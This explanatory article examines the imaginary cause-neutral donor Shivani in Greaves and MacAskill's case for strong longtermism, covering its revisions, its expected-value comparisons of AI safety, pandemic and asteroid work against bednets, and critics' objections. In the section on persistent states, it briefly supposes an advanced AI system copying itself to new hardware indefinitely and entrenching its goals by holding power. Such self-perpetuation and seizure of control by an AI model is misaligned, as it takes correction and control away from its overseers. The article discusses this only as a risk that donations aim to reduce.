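# The Shivani Donor Example in Greaves and MacAskill's Case for Strong Longtermism

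## The example and how it changed between versions

Shivani is an imaginary philanthropist who has some money to give away and wants to do the most good with it. She is the central example in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford released in September 2019. The paper defends strong longtermism, the view that our actions today matter most for their impact on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a donor in Shivani's position should choose mainly by what her gift might do for people living more than a century from now, and that its effects before then will seldom matter except to break ties.

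Shivani has $10,000 and aims to spend it "in whatever way would most improve the world", ruling out no kind of project in advance. Greaves and MacAskill call her the cause-neutral philanthropist, a cause being a field of charitable work such as global health or the prevention of nuclear war. They add in a footnote that she could equally be an official in charge of a public budget, provided that the budget existed to do good in general and not for a specific purpose such as running a transport system.

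Longtermism is plainly false of some choices, so it has to be defended for particular ones. Greaves (2019), in *The Case for Longtermism*, a talk from June of that year, gave the example of clicking one's fingers. The only effect anyone could expect is a slightly sore hand for a few seconds, so the far future has no bearing on whether to do it. A whole menu of such actions would be a counterexample to longtermism. The interesting question is whether the thesis holds for choices that people with resources really face, and Greaves and MacAskill defend it first for Shivani's choice.

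### The terms

Strong longtermism has an axiological form, about which options are better, and a deontic form, about which options one ought to choose. The better option may not be the one a person ought to choose. For example, someone might think the world would be better if a father gave his daughter's university fund to famine relief, but that he has no duty to do so. In the 2019 wording, the axiological form is that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among a fairly small group of options whose effects on the far future are best. The deontic form makes the same claim about the option one ought to choose.

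"Best" here means best given the information available when the agent decides, which philosophers call *ex ante*. A wise bet that fails was still the best option in this sense. Likewise, what the agent "ought" to do depends on what they ought to believe at the time.

Greaves and MacAskill define the near future as the time from the moment of decision to a cut-off, which they suggest could be 100 or even 1,000 years later. The far future is everything after that. People usually mean something much nearer when they talk about the long term. Under this definition, a vaccine programme that pays off in 2060 is a near-future project, and so is most climate policy, to the extent that its benefits arrive within the century.

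Greaves and MacAskill compare options with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in a thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save three. They judge outcomes by total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who exist only because of the choice. They hold both assumptions provisionally, mostly to keep the exposition simple, and think the conclusion would hold under most plausible alternatives. Neither assumption is part of the definition of strong longtermism, so rejecting one weakens an argument for the thesis but does not show that the thesis is false.

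### What each stipulation does

Shivani is cause-neutral, so she can compare very different projects. In her talk, Greaves contrasted Shivani with a philanthropist who is motivated by a passion for opera and wants to fund it, and who therefore never considers whether to support malaria or AI safety work. In the 2019 paper, Shivani could fund clean-energy research, better methods of political decision-making, technical work on safe artificial intelligence, defence against asteroids, or research into which of these would do the most good. The alternative is antimalarial bednets, the standard example of an excellent donation for the near future.

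Shivani, as Greaves described her, assumes that one can compare the good done by very different kinds of project. A reader who doubts that a child's survival this year can be measured on the same scale as a slightly lower chance of human extinction will disagree with the example before any estimate appears. Most people who run a foundation or a ministry never need to decide whether such comparisons are possible, since somebody has already divided the budget by cause.

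Shivani's aim links the axiological claim to the deontic one. Suppose that the best option for her is one of those that are best for the far future. She wants only to do the most good, so she has reason to take that option as a means to her own end. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in the same footnote that, given her stipulated aim, it is "almost trivially the case" that the deontic claim follows from the axiological one. They need no theory of duty for this step, but the conclusion depends on her aim. The argument gives no reason to think that everyone must share that aim, or that a donor who feels bound to her home town does wrong by giving there. For people unlike Shivani, they offer a separate argument that very high stakes tend to override ordinary permissions to favour one's own concerns.

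The benefits of a gift depend on what would have happened without it. In the 2019 paper, the baseline is that Shivani "does nothing" with the money, which stays in her bank account indefinitely. Greaves had used a more vivid baseline in her talk, in which Shivani withdraws some banknotes and burns them. Doing nothing is different from saving the money in a fund until a good chance to help the far future comes along, which is one of the options Shivani is choosing between.

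Greaves and MacAskill say that their conclusion does not depend on this choice of baseline. This is clearly right for the ranking of options, because changing the baseline raises or lowers every option's benefit by the same amount. Ratios of benefits, however, do depend on the baseline. If Shivani would otherwise have given to bednets, then bednets would have no benefit over the baseline, and "ten times the benefit of bednets" would be meaningless. Using idle money as the baseline avoids this problem because each project is then credited with everything it does.

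### From the talk to the book

In the earliest version, a June 2019 talk, Shivani is an "open-minded philanthropist" who controls, for the sake of argument, $5 billion, far more than she has later. Greaves told her audience that the amount did not matter. By September it had fallen to $10,000, but the argument kept the same structure.

The size of Shivani's gift doesn't affect the comparison between near-future and far-future benefits if the good a project does grows roughly in proportion to the money spent on it and expected value is the right guide to choice. A smaller gift then reduces both benefits by about the same proportion. But it also reduces the already small probability that her own gift averts a catastrophe, so someone who distrusts very small probabilities could accept the argument for the billionaire and reject it for the donor with $10,000.

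The claim about her changed over the same summer. In the talk, Greaves held that the options with the highest expected value get most of that value from effects beyond the cut-off. The paper's definition requires only that the best option be among those that are best for the far future. A project that did more good than any other both before and after the cut-off, but did nine tenths of its good before the cut-off, would fit the paper's definition but not the talk's claim.

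In most of the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill defend the thesis for Shivani's decision alone. They turn to other people, such as a graduate choosing a career, only near the end.

The June 2021 revision of *The case for strong longtermism* reverses this order. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) begin with a whole society deciding how to spend its resources, with no restriction on cause. Shivani first appears in the fifth section, as an individual philanthropist deciding where to give. Her description no longer includes the $10,000, which instead appears in an illustration of scale. If a billion dollars spent on asteroid defence cuts this century's risk of a collision by 1 in 120,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by 1 in 12 billion. Since the near-future good she could do shrinks in the same proportion, the result for society carries over to her. Greaves and MacAskill call this reasoning both naive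 and "approximately correct", then answer several ways of resisting it.

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill had already started from billion-dollar programmes and assumed, for simplicity, that a gift of $10,000 does its proportional share. This scaling assumption was then part of the main argument, so any doubt about it was a doubt about the central case. Since 2021, the central case has been a society with billions to spend, and the assumption supports only the extension to individuals. The argument would therefore lose less if the Shivani example were dropped.

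The thesis also changed. The 2021 definition covers the most important decision situations facing agents today, rather than "a wide class of decision situations", and it has two clauses. Any option that is near-best overall must also be near-best for the far future, and it must do much more good after the cut-off than before it. One clause restores the idea from the talk, and the other keeps the idea that had replaced it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important decisions are how a society spends its money, how an individual spends theirs, and which career a person chooses. Shivani is an example of an individual deciding how to spend money.

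The 2021 paper no longer spells out Shivani's aim, so the easy step from "best" to "ought" is no longer visible either. The paper reaches its deontic conclusion through a moral argument about high stakes, which is meant to hold whether or not the agent set out to maximise the good. Thornley's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the paper, accordingly introduces the two forms of strong longtermism as separate claims, one about the value of our actions and one about what we should do.

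The 2021 version has fewer worked examples than the 2019 version, which included climate change, the design of a future world government, and speeding up human progress in general. It concentrates instead on preventing extinction and on shaping the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far outperform people at almost everything. The assumed size of the future grew from 10<sup>15</sup> expected people to a main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup>, although Greaves and MacAskill now also test the argument on much lower figures. They describe the baseline differently too, as one in which the resources are "simply wasted".

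Oxford University Press published the paper on 2 September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

### Which effects the example compares

In both versions, Greaves and MacAskill look for one option whose far-future benefits are many times greater than the largest near-future benefits that any option can bring. If such an option exists, they argue, strong longtermism is true of the decision. They do not need to add up all the effects of a gift to AI safety and of a gift of bednets and compare the totals.

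For example, suppose the most good Shivani can do in the near future is 1 unit, the most she can do in the far future is 10, and the option that achieves the 10 does no net harm in the near future. Her best option overall must then be worth at least 10, because she could choose that one. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 9 must come from the far future, which is nine tenths of the most she can achieve there. Greaves and MacAskill make this reasoning exact in an appendix to the 2021 version, where they call the ratio between the two maxima the benefit ratio.

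For the near-future figure, Greaves and MacAskill use bednets, and in the 2021 paper they put the cost of saving a life this way at about $4,000. The bednet benchmark, which a far-future project has to beat, is the good that the same money would do if spent on bednets. It excludes any effects bednets have after the cut-off. A child who survives malaria may have descendants, and her country may grow richer and better governed because fewer of its people are ill, with consequences lasting centuries. Greaves and MacAskill expressly say that they are not considering such effects.

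The omission does not undermine strong longtermism as Greaves and MacAskill define it. If bednets had enormous benefits in the far future, they would be among the best options for the far future, and strong longtermism would still be true. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this possibility but think it unlikely. Shivani, however, has to decide which project to fund. The example compares the far-future effects of giving to AI safety with the near-future effects of giving to bednets. To know that AI safety is the better gift, she would also need to know its near-future effects and the far-future effects of bednets, which the benchmark leaves out.

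## The argument that Shivani should fund the long-term future

The argument for Shivani to fund the long-term future starts with the number of people who may live in it. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so that future would contain 10<sup>17</sup> people. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives 10<sup>15</sup> expected people, or roughly 100,000 for each person alive today.

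The expected future is 100,000 times as long as the next hundred years. A project that does a steady amount of good in every century to come therefore does more expected good than one that helps only this century, if its effect per century is more than a hundred-thousandth as large. That threshold is very low, but some project still has to meet it, and most of the argument consists of examples that might.

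### What $10,000 buys

One example from 2019 concerns a world government. Suppose Shivani thinks there is a 1% chance that one forms in the next century. Suppose also that $1 billion of well-chosen grants, for instance for research on how to design its institutions, would raise well-being in the average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. Her $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption of proportional returns it does as much good as saving 100 lives:

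1% × 0.1% × 0.1% × 10<sup>15</sup> × 1/100,000 = 100

For AI safety, they suppose that $1 billion would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by 0.001 percentage points. Her share of that is worth 100,000 lives:

0.001% × 10<sup>15</sup> × 1/100,000 = 100,000

At the 2019 figure of $3,500 a life, bednets would save about three people for the same money. That makes the world-government project about 35 times as good as bednets, and AI safety about 35,000 times as good. Someone who thinks two of the world-government percentages are each ten times too high would expect the project to save one life instead of 100, and would prefer bednets. If the AI safety estimate were a thousand times too high, AI safety would still be about 35 times as good as bednets.

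In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill repeated the exercise with three estimates of the expected number of future people. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, because of the chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital beings. Their low estimate, 10<sup>18</sup>, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. The lowest, 10<sup>14</sup>, corresponds to humanity lasting a million more years on Earth, with no chance of anything larger. Their results are per $100, and the table converts them to lives saved, or the equivalent, per $10,000.

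| Use of $10,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> future people | 10<sup>14</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Pandemic prevention | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 2 |
| Further asteroid detection | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 30 | 0.003 |
| Bednets, at $4,000 a life | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill combine a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century with a guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. This gives 0.001%, the same as in 2019. The pandemic figure is based on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by 1%. For asteroids, the money would fund a search for the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, which would cost up to $1.2 billion. Thornley puts the resulting cut in extinction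 risk at 1 in 300 billion.

All three projects beat bednets on the two larger population estimates. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of its cost-effectiveness. Estimates for bednets have much firmer support. In a worked example from Guinea, GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator, estimated that $4,500 delivers about 1,000 nets, that families use 795 of them, and that these protect 1,431 people. It then used trials of nets to estimate how many deaths to expect with and without them. After allowing for other funders moving their money elsewhere, it concluded that the $4,500 saves about one life.

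To match bednets, AI safety needs only 25 billion future people, or two and a half centuries' worth at 10 billion per century. Pandemic prevention needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and asteroid detection about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Anyone who accepts the AI figure can therefore reach the conclusion without assuming a vast future, but for the other two projects the conclusion depends on how many people the future will contain.

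Estimates for the same kind of project can also differ enormously. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a popular version of the argument, also assume 10<sup>14</sup> future people. They cite Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century, or $400 per life saved. On that estimate, Shivani's $10,000 would save 25 people rather than 0.003, far more than it would save if spent on bednets. The estimates differ mainly because Greaves and MacAskill's working paper implies a much smaller remaining risk of extinction from large asteroids, only about 1 in 15 billion this century.

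The cost of saving a life with bednets has changed much less. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, the nets GiveWell funded from 2022 to 2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved, or 1.8 lives for $10,000. Pandemic prevention on the lowest population estimate also saves 1.8 before rounding, so bednets have lost the small lead they had in 2021 and the two are now level. In 2026, however, GiveWell made a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that it expects to avert about 67,000 deaths. At about $4,100 per death averted, bednets would be slightly ahead again. No other ranking in the table changes.

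### From one good project to the general thesis

One sufficiently good project is enough to make strong longtermism true of Shivani's decision, as the earlier example with benefits of 1 and 10 units showed. By the same reasoning, if the best far-future benefit is at least ten times the best near-future benefit and no option does net harm in the near future, the best option overall must achieve at least nine tenths of the best far-future benefit.

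The result extends to nearly best options. In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill show that, with the same ratio of ten, any option worth at least 90% of the best total achieves at least 80% of the best far-future benefit. Such an option does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill leave out options that do net near-future harm when they prove this part of the thesis, because if those options were included, the best option overall might do much less far-future good than another. Suppose one project would do 100 units of good in the far future and 95 units of harm in the near future, while another would do 10 units of good in the far future and no harm. The second project is better overall, by 10 to 5, but it achieves only a tenth of the best far-future benefit.

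Bednets may also not be the best near-future option. Greaves and MacAskill mention that preventing farm animal suffering might do more good per dollar, but they set it aside to avoid comparing species. Even on the lowest population estimate, though, their AI figure is 4,000 times the bednet figure. A near-future project would have to be more than 400 times as good as bednets to bring the ratio below ten.

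### Why the effects might last

Each of these sums multiplies a change made now by the expected number of future people, so the change has to last. According to the washing-out hypothesis, the expected effects of an action fade so fast that its near-future effects dominate. Greaves considered this kind of worry the most serious objection to longtermism, and said it was why, on some days, she did not believe the view herself.

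Greaves's answer, which she and MacAskill developed in both papers, is to look for persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind blows the ball around the grass, so a small push makes no lasting difference to its position. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a push that changes which hole it falls into has a lasting effect. Shivani needs a case where the world could soon settle into one of several such states, some much better than others, and where her money can change the odds.

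Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent, though less so, because later disasters could end it. A world government might last because no rival states would exist to defeat it or offer its citizens a better model. New technology could also help it prevent revolts. An advanced AI system could copy itself to new hardware indefinitely. If it held power, the goals its makers gave it might shape the world for as long as civilisation lasted.

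The benefit of speeding up progress can eventually end, even though it appears lasting. If Shivani's gift made every later improvement in living standards arrive a year early, people would be better off for as long as standards kept rising. But Greaves expects progress to level off eventually, and from then on people would be no better off than without the gift. The total benefit could still be very large if the final level were far above today's, for example because humanity had settled many other planets.

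The world-government calculation already accounts for washing out by including a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. If that chance were 0.001%, Shivani's gift would be worth one life and bednets would be better. Persistent states are a reason to think that some effects last, but they do not determine how likely any given effect is to last.

### Neglect and the size of her gift

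Most donors and governments care more about the near future than Shivani does, and Greaves and MacAskill think this leaves her better opportunities. Funders tend to pay for the cheapest good projects first, so the next dollar in a crowded field usually does less good. Greaves compared the possible projects to fruit on a tree, with short-term projects on one side and long-term projects on the other. Other donors have picked the low fruit mainly from the short-term side, so if any grew on the long-term side, much of it should still be there.

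In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument. They report that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on AI safety and policy, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. The $30 million figure dates from 2020 and covers a single funder, so it is a poor guide to what another $10,000 would achieve in 2026. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments support from a more expansive form that would still hold with much larger investment in long-term priorities. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

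Diminishing returns also affect the assumption that $10,000 does one hundred-thousandth as much good as $1 billion. If a charity funds its best remaining projects first, the first $10,000 does more than its proportional share. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the benefits of bednets stay roughly proportional to spending even at very large sums, so a smaller budget should make funding the far future compare more favourably with funding bednets.

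The opposite would hold if a project achieved nothing until it was fully funded, like a telescope that is useless when half built. Greaves and MacAskill accept that returns might increase with scale, but they think diminishing returns are much more likely, as in many other fields. They add that many organisations working on these risks accept small donations and would expand if they received more.

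### Paying for research or waiting

Even if Shivani finds none of these projects convincing, she might still have a reason not to buy bednets, because she could fund research into which long-term projects work or save her money until a better one appears. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that far-future projects are too intractable to fund only if none available now has a worthwhile expected effect and it is nearly certain that none ever will.

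In her talk, Greaves gave a numerical example of the research option. Shivani spends half her fund on research, which has a 20% chance of finding a good project, and puts the other half into whatever the researchers recommend. Greaves said that this beats bednets if the project found is more than five times as good as the best short-term option. But a 20% chance of finding a project five times as good breaks even only if the research is free or the fivefold figure already accounts for its cost.

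Suppose instead that returns are proportional to spending and that "five times as good" means per dollar. Let the good done by spending the whole fund on bednets be 1, and let the project found by the research do k times as much good per dollar. Only half the fund is left to spend on that project, so the plan's expected value is 0.2 × k/2, or 0.1k. This is better than spending the whole fund on bednets only if k is greater than ten.

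This assumes that Shivani does no good with the remaining half if the research fails. If she spends it on bednets, she gains another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and k has to exceed six. If the research cost a tenth of her fund and had the same chance of success, the project it identified would only have to be about 1.6 times as good as bednets. Funding research therefore remains a viable option after this correction, provided that there are projects much better than bednets to find.

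With only $10,000, Shivani can fund little research and would have little left to spend on the results. Greaves and MacAskill expect most of the benefit to come from later philanthropists and governments who act on the findings. The value of her gift then depends on how much money these funders control and whether they pay attention to the research.

Saving depends on the money surviving as well as growing. According to Greaves and MacAskill, risky investments earned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. They expect future returns to be lower, but still higher than the annual risk of losing control of a long-term fund. Even a 90% chance that someone misuses the money within a century works out to only about 2% a year. At a return of 5% and a 2% yearly risk of losing everything, $10,000 would have an expected value of about $174,000 after 100 years. Benjamin Franklin left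 £1,000 to Boston in 1790 on terms that kept part of the money invested for two centuries, and by 1990 it had grown to almost $5 million.

### Two moral objections

In the pandemic and asteroid calculations, preventing extinction counts as saving everyone who would have lived afterwards. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Greaves accepted that the case for preventing extinction may depend on total utilitarianism.

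Greaves and MacAskill reply with cases in which a large population will exist either way. A dictator might use advanced AI to entrench a cruel regime, or an AI system with bad goals might govern a huge civilisation, perhaps made up largely of conscious AIs. Preventing either outcome would make future lives better, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on the value of creating more lives. A different policy would also cause different people to be born, and "narrow" person-affecting views imply that the two futures therefore can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill find narrow views implausible for that reason. "Wide" versions allow the comparison even though the individuals differ.

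The reply leaves AI safety and the world government as reasons to fund the far future, but not the prevention of pandemics or asteroid strikes. It also leaves the AI calculation incomplete, because that calculation values a catastrophe as the loss of every future life. On a person-affecting view, the loss depends on how much worse those lives would be. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill chose not to calculate figures for other moral views.

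If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive now, and a donor counted only those people, $10,000 spent on AI safety would save 0.8 of a life on the 2021 figures, about a third of what the same amount spent on bednets would save. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. But Shivani's standard for funding a project is higher than a government's, because she compares each project with some of the cheapest ways to save a life anywhere.

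The other objection is that well-being matters less the later it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. They imagine a population whose size and well-being stay constant forever. At a discount of 1% a year, they say, everything after the first century counts for about a third as much as the first century. In fact it counts for about 58% as much, which is a little over a third of the total.

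The argument still fails at that rate. With 10 billion people per century, the future after the first hundred years would count for about 3.7 billion lives instead of 10<sup>15</sup>. Shivani's gift to AI safety would then be worth about 0.4 of a life in the far future, well below the bednet figure.

Greaves and MacAskill reject any such discount on well-being, as do almost all moral philosophers. People can reasonably prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years because they expect to be richer later, but pain hurts just as much whenever it comes. Greaves and colleagues think it clear that one should save two people from torture in a hundred years' time rather than one person in ten years' time. A discount of 1% a year would favour saving the one, because the two together would count for only about 0.8 times as much.

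Greaves and MacAskill think the weakest points of their case are the cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects, the problem of cluelessness (having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better long-run effects), and the worry that expected value is too "fanatical" a guide when the chance of success is tiny and the payoff is enormous.

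## The view that her estimates cannot support the choice

Vaden Masrani (2020), a graduate student in machine learning, made Shivani's arithmetic a main target of his essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*. He was answering the 2019 paper, whose figures imply that her $10,000 saves about 3 lives through bednets, 100 through the world-government project and 100,000 through AI safety. He objected that only the bednet figure comes from measurement. He argued that the other two come from "entirely made up numbers", and that comparing them with the bednet figure treats ignorance as knowledge.

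In a footnote, Masrani added that Shivani could have kept funding bednets if the paper had assumed ten trillion future people instead of a quadrillion. That is true of the world-government project, which would then save 1 life instead of 100, but AI safety would still save 1,000.

The difference between measured and invented numbers is a matter of degree. GiveWell's figure also involves judgement, for instance about what other funders would do, and some far-future estimates are partly measured, though the one for AI is not. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill start from a published estimate of a 1 in 150 million chance that one more than 10 kilometres across will hit Earth this century. They then assume that such a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that detecting the asteroid in advance would let people cut the chance of extinction by a twentieth.

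In the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post *A case against strong longtermism*, Masrani suggested that people should compare subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities, never with ones derived from data. But Shivani has one gift to make, and a rule against comparing AI safety with bednets gives her no reason to choose bednets. To prefer them, she has to think that AI safety work would do less good than saving 3 lives, which is itself an estimate made without data.

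### Infinitely many futures

Masrani also argued that the expected number of future people is undefined. His reason was that there are infinitely many possible futures, since in one of them somebody shouts "1", in another somebody shouts "2", and so on. He compared them to an endless row of balls, alternately white and black. Half the balls seem to be black, but if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, two thirds seem to be black. No order is the correct one, so he concluded that the probability of drawing a black ball is meaningless, and so is the probability of a future that ends in catastrophe.

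The example shows only that counting can't supply a probability when the set is infinite, not that there is none. If the first ball in the original row has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the probabilities add up to 1, with 2/3 going to the white balls and 1/3 to the black. Rearranging the row doesn't change these totals, because each ball keeps its probability. Nor does Shivani need a probability for every future. She can divide the futures into those with an AI catastrophe this century and those without, and give each group a probability, although each contains infinitely many futures.

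People assign probabilities to everyday events all the time. Max Daniel, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that Masrani's argument would rule out doing so for the number of guests at tomorrow's party. Another commenter made the same point about rolling a die, since someone could shout any number while the die was in the air.

However, assigning a probability to every possibility doesn't guarantee a finite expected value. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of 2 future people, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the total grows without limit. Greaves and MacAskill's calculations use finite populations, and MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, replied that their argument doesn't rely on infinities. But leaving out the unbounded possibilities is still a decision that someone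 has to make.

Masrani made this point in 2021, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, using the Pasadena game, a gamble with no expected value because its possible winnings add up to different totals depending on the order of addition. Someone who sees even a tiny chance of playing it after ordering a pizza can't give the pizza an expected value either. The same would be true of bednets, so the problem gives Shivani no reason to prefer them. Masrani accepted that people may assume a probability measure over futures and ignore such games, as statisticians do. But he argued that they must then defend the assumption with data or a well-supported theory, and that Shivani has neither.

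### Whether any estimate could count against AI safety

Ben Chugg (2020), in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, argued that nothing could refute reasoning like Shivani's. If a critic thinks AI safety work has almost no chance of success, its defender can always assume a larger future population. Chugg noted that if Shivani cut her estimate from 0.001% to 0.00001%, AI safety would still be more than twice as good as bednets. The advantage is larger on the 2019 figures, where AI safety would save 1,000 lives, about 350 times as many as bednets.

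The charge goes too far, because some calculations in the 2021 paper do favour bednets. On its lowest population estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic prevention both save fewer lives. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a case in which AI safety does worse. Suppose that there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. Shivani's $10,000 would then save a tenth of a life, against 2.5 for bednets:

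10<sup>14</sup> × 0.001% × 0.001% × 1/100,000 = 0.1

The ranking reverses only if both doubts are correct. If the risk were that low but $1 billion still prevented 1% of catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, her gift would save 100 lives. If the effect of spending were that low but the risk were 0.1%, as they also assume, it would save 10.

Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. They reply that one can be right to call someone's probabilities unreasonable without having a watertight argument against them, but they acknowledge that the issue is contentious and needs more research. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, fifty times their own figure. They cite no survey for the effect of spending $1 billion, so that number is easier to doubt.

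Linch, a commenter on Chugg's post, proposed checking forecasters' track records on other questions, but Chugg preferred to judge their arguments directly. Linch conceded that such checks become somewhat meaningless for very small probabilities, possibly even for ones as large as 1 in 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of catastrophe at exactly 1 in 1,000 and expect $1 billion to reduce it by 1 in 100,000. Good forecasters may deserve more trust than bad ones, but nobody can test them on probabilities this small.

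### A range of probabilities

If every exact probability seems arbitrary, Shivani could hold a range instead. Philosophers represent such an opinion as a set of probability functions, each assigning a probability to every relevant possibility. On the usual rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set.

Suppose that she is sure of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, but puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the share of that risk that $1 billion would prevent between 0.001% and 1%. Her gift to AI safety would then be worth between 0.1 and 10,000 lives. Since bednets save 2.5, AI safety does better on some functions and worse on others, so neither option is better. This holds even if most of the range favours AI safety, because the rule gives no function more weight than another.

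Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range includes the figure of 0.1. They admit that this is less clear than their claim that 0.1 would be unreasonable as a single estimate. The difference matters because the low figure can block the ranking even if Shivani doesn't believe it, as long as she can't rule it out. In that case, they say, strong longtermism is "at least not determinately true".

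### The long-run effects of bednets

The bednet benchmark leaves out the effects of bednets after the cut-off. In the discussion of Masrani's post, a commenter, Owen, pointed out that AI safety can therefore beat the benchmark without being better than bednets overall. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that bednets are the best way to improve the far future, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the project that does the most good this century also did the most good over all later centuries.

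Suppose that, on the 2019 figures, $10,000 of bednets also had far-future benefits worth 200,000 lives. Bednets would then be better than AI safety, and almost all of their value would come from the far future. If they instead did far-future harm equal to the loss of 200,000 lives, they would be worse than burning the money. Strong longtermism would be true of Shivani's decision in both cases, but she should buy bednets only in the first.

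Small effects are enough to create this problem. With 10<sup>15</sup> future people at stake, a change of 3 in a quadrillion in the probability of extinction matters as much as saving 3 lives. It would be very hard to show that a shipment of nets has no effect of that size, or to tell whether it raises or lowers the risk.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) describes how such effects might arise. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies have produced conflicting results. A larger population may damage the environment but also produce more inventions. Healthier children may make a country richer, which could in turn affect the risk of extinction. Mogensen argues that evidence this mixed doesn't justify precise probabilities. He instead combines a range of probability functions with the maximality rule,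 which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the range.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. He thinks the wish has better long-run effects under some reasonable probability function, so a donor who cares only about doing the most good is not required to prefer bednets. He admits that he cannot prove the range of reasonable probability functions must be so wide, and he relies largely on intuition.

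If Shivani's range is equally wide, the maximality rule permits her to fund either bednets or AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill answer a simpler version of the worry. Even a shopping trip may change who is born centuries later. But nobody can tell whether such effects will be good or bad, so they plausibly cancel out in expectation. Work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

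Shivani's gift can have a high expected value even if it is only slightly likelier to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Suppose that it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a chance nine tenths as large of causing one. With 10<sup>15</sup> future people at stake, it still saves 10,000 lives in expectation. But if she holds a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate, success must be likelier than harm across the whole range for her estimates to support the gift. She may not be able to say that it is if, for example, she suspects that safety research makes AI systems more useful and so brings dangerous ones sooner.

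Even if AI safety helps on every function, bednets might help more on some of them. On the 2019 figures, $10,000 of nets would then have to do as much for the future as lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, and $1 billion of nets as much as lowering it by 1 in 100,000. If Shivani can rule that out, she can rank AI safety above bednets. Mogensen's argument is stronger against choosing between two near-future charities, though he also doubts there is good evidence that projects to prevent extinction work.

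### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Masrani pointed out that someone in the year 1200 could not have conceived of the internet, so they could not have given it even a low probability. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar case, in which people in the Middle Ages try to improve the far future. The benefits of science might never have occurred to them, and they might have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today presumably overlook things that are just as important. Philosophers call this conscious unawareness, because people know they are missing something but not what it is.

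Greaves and MacAskill reply that Shivani can include "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" as one item in her calculation. Learning more might change her estimates, but so might learning any ordinary fact, and the question is what is rational given what she knows now. An undiscovered project better than all the known ones would not weaken their case, which requires only one sufficiently good project.

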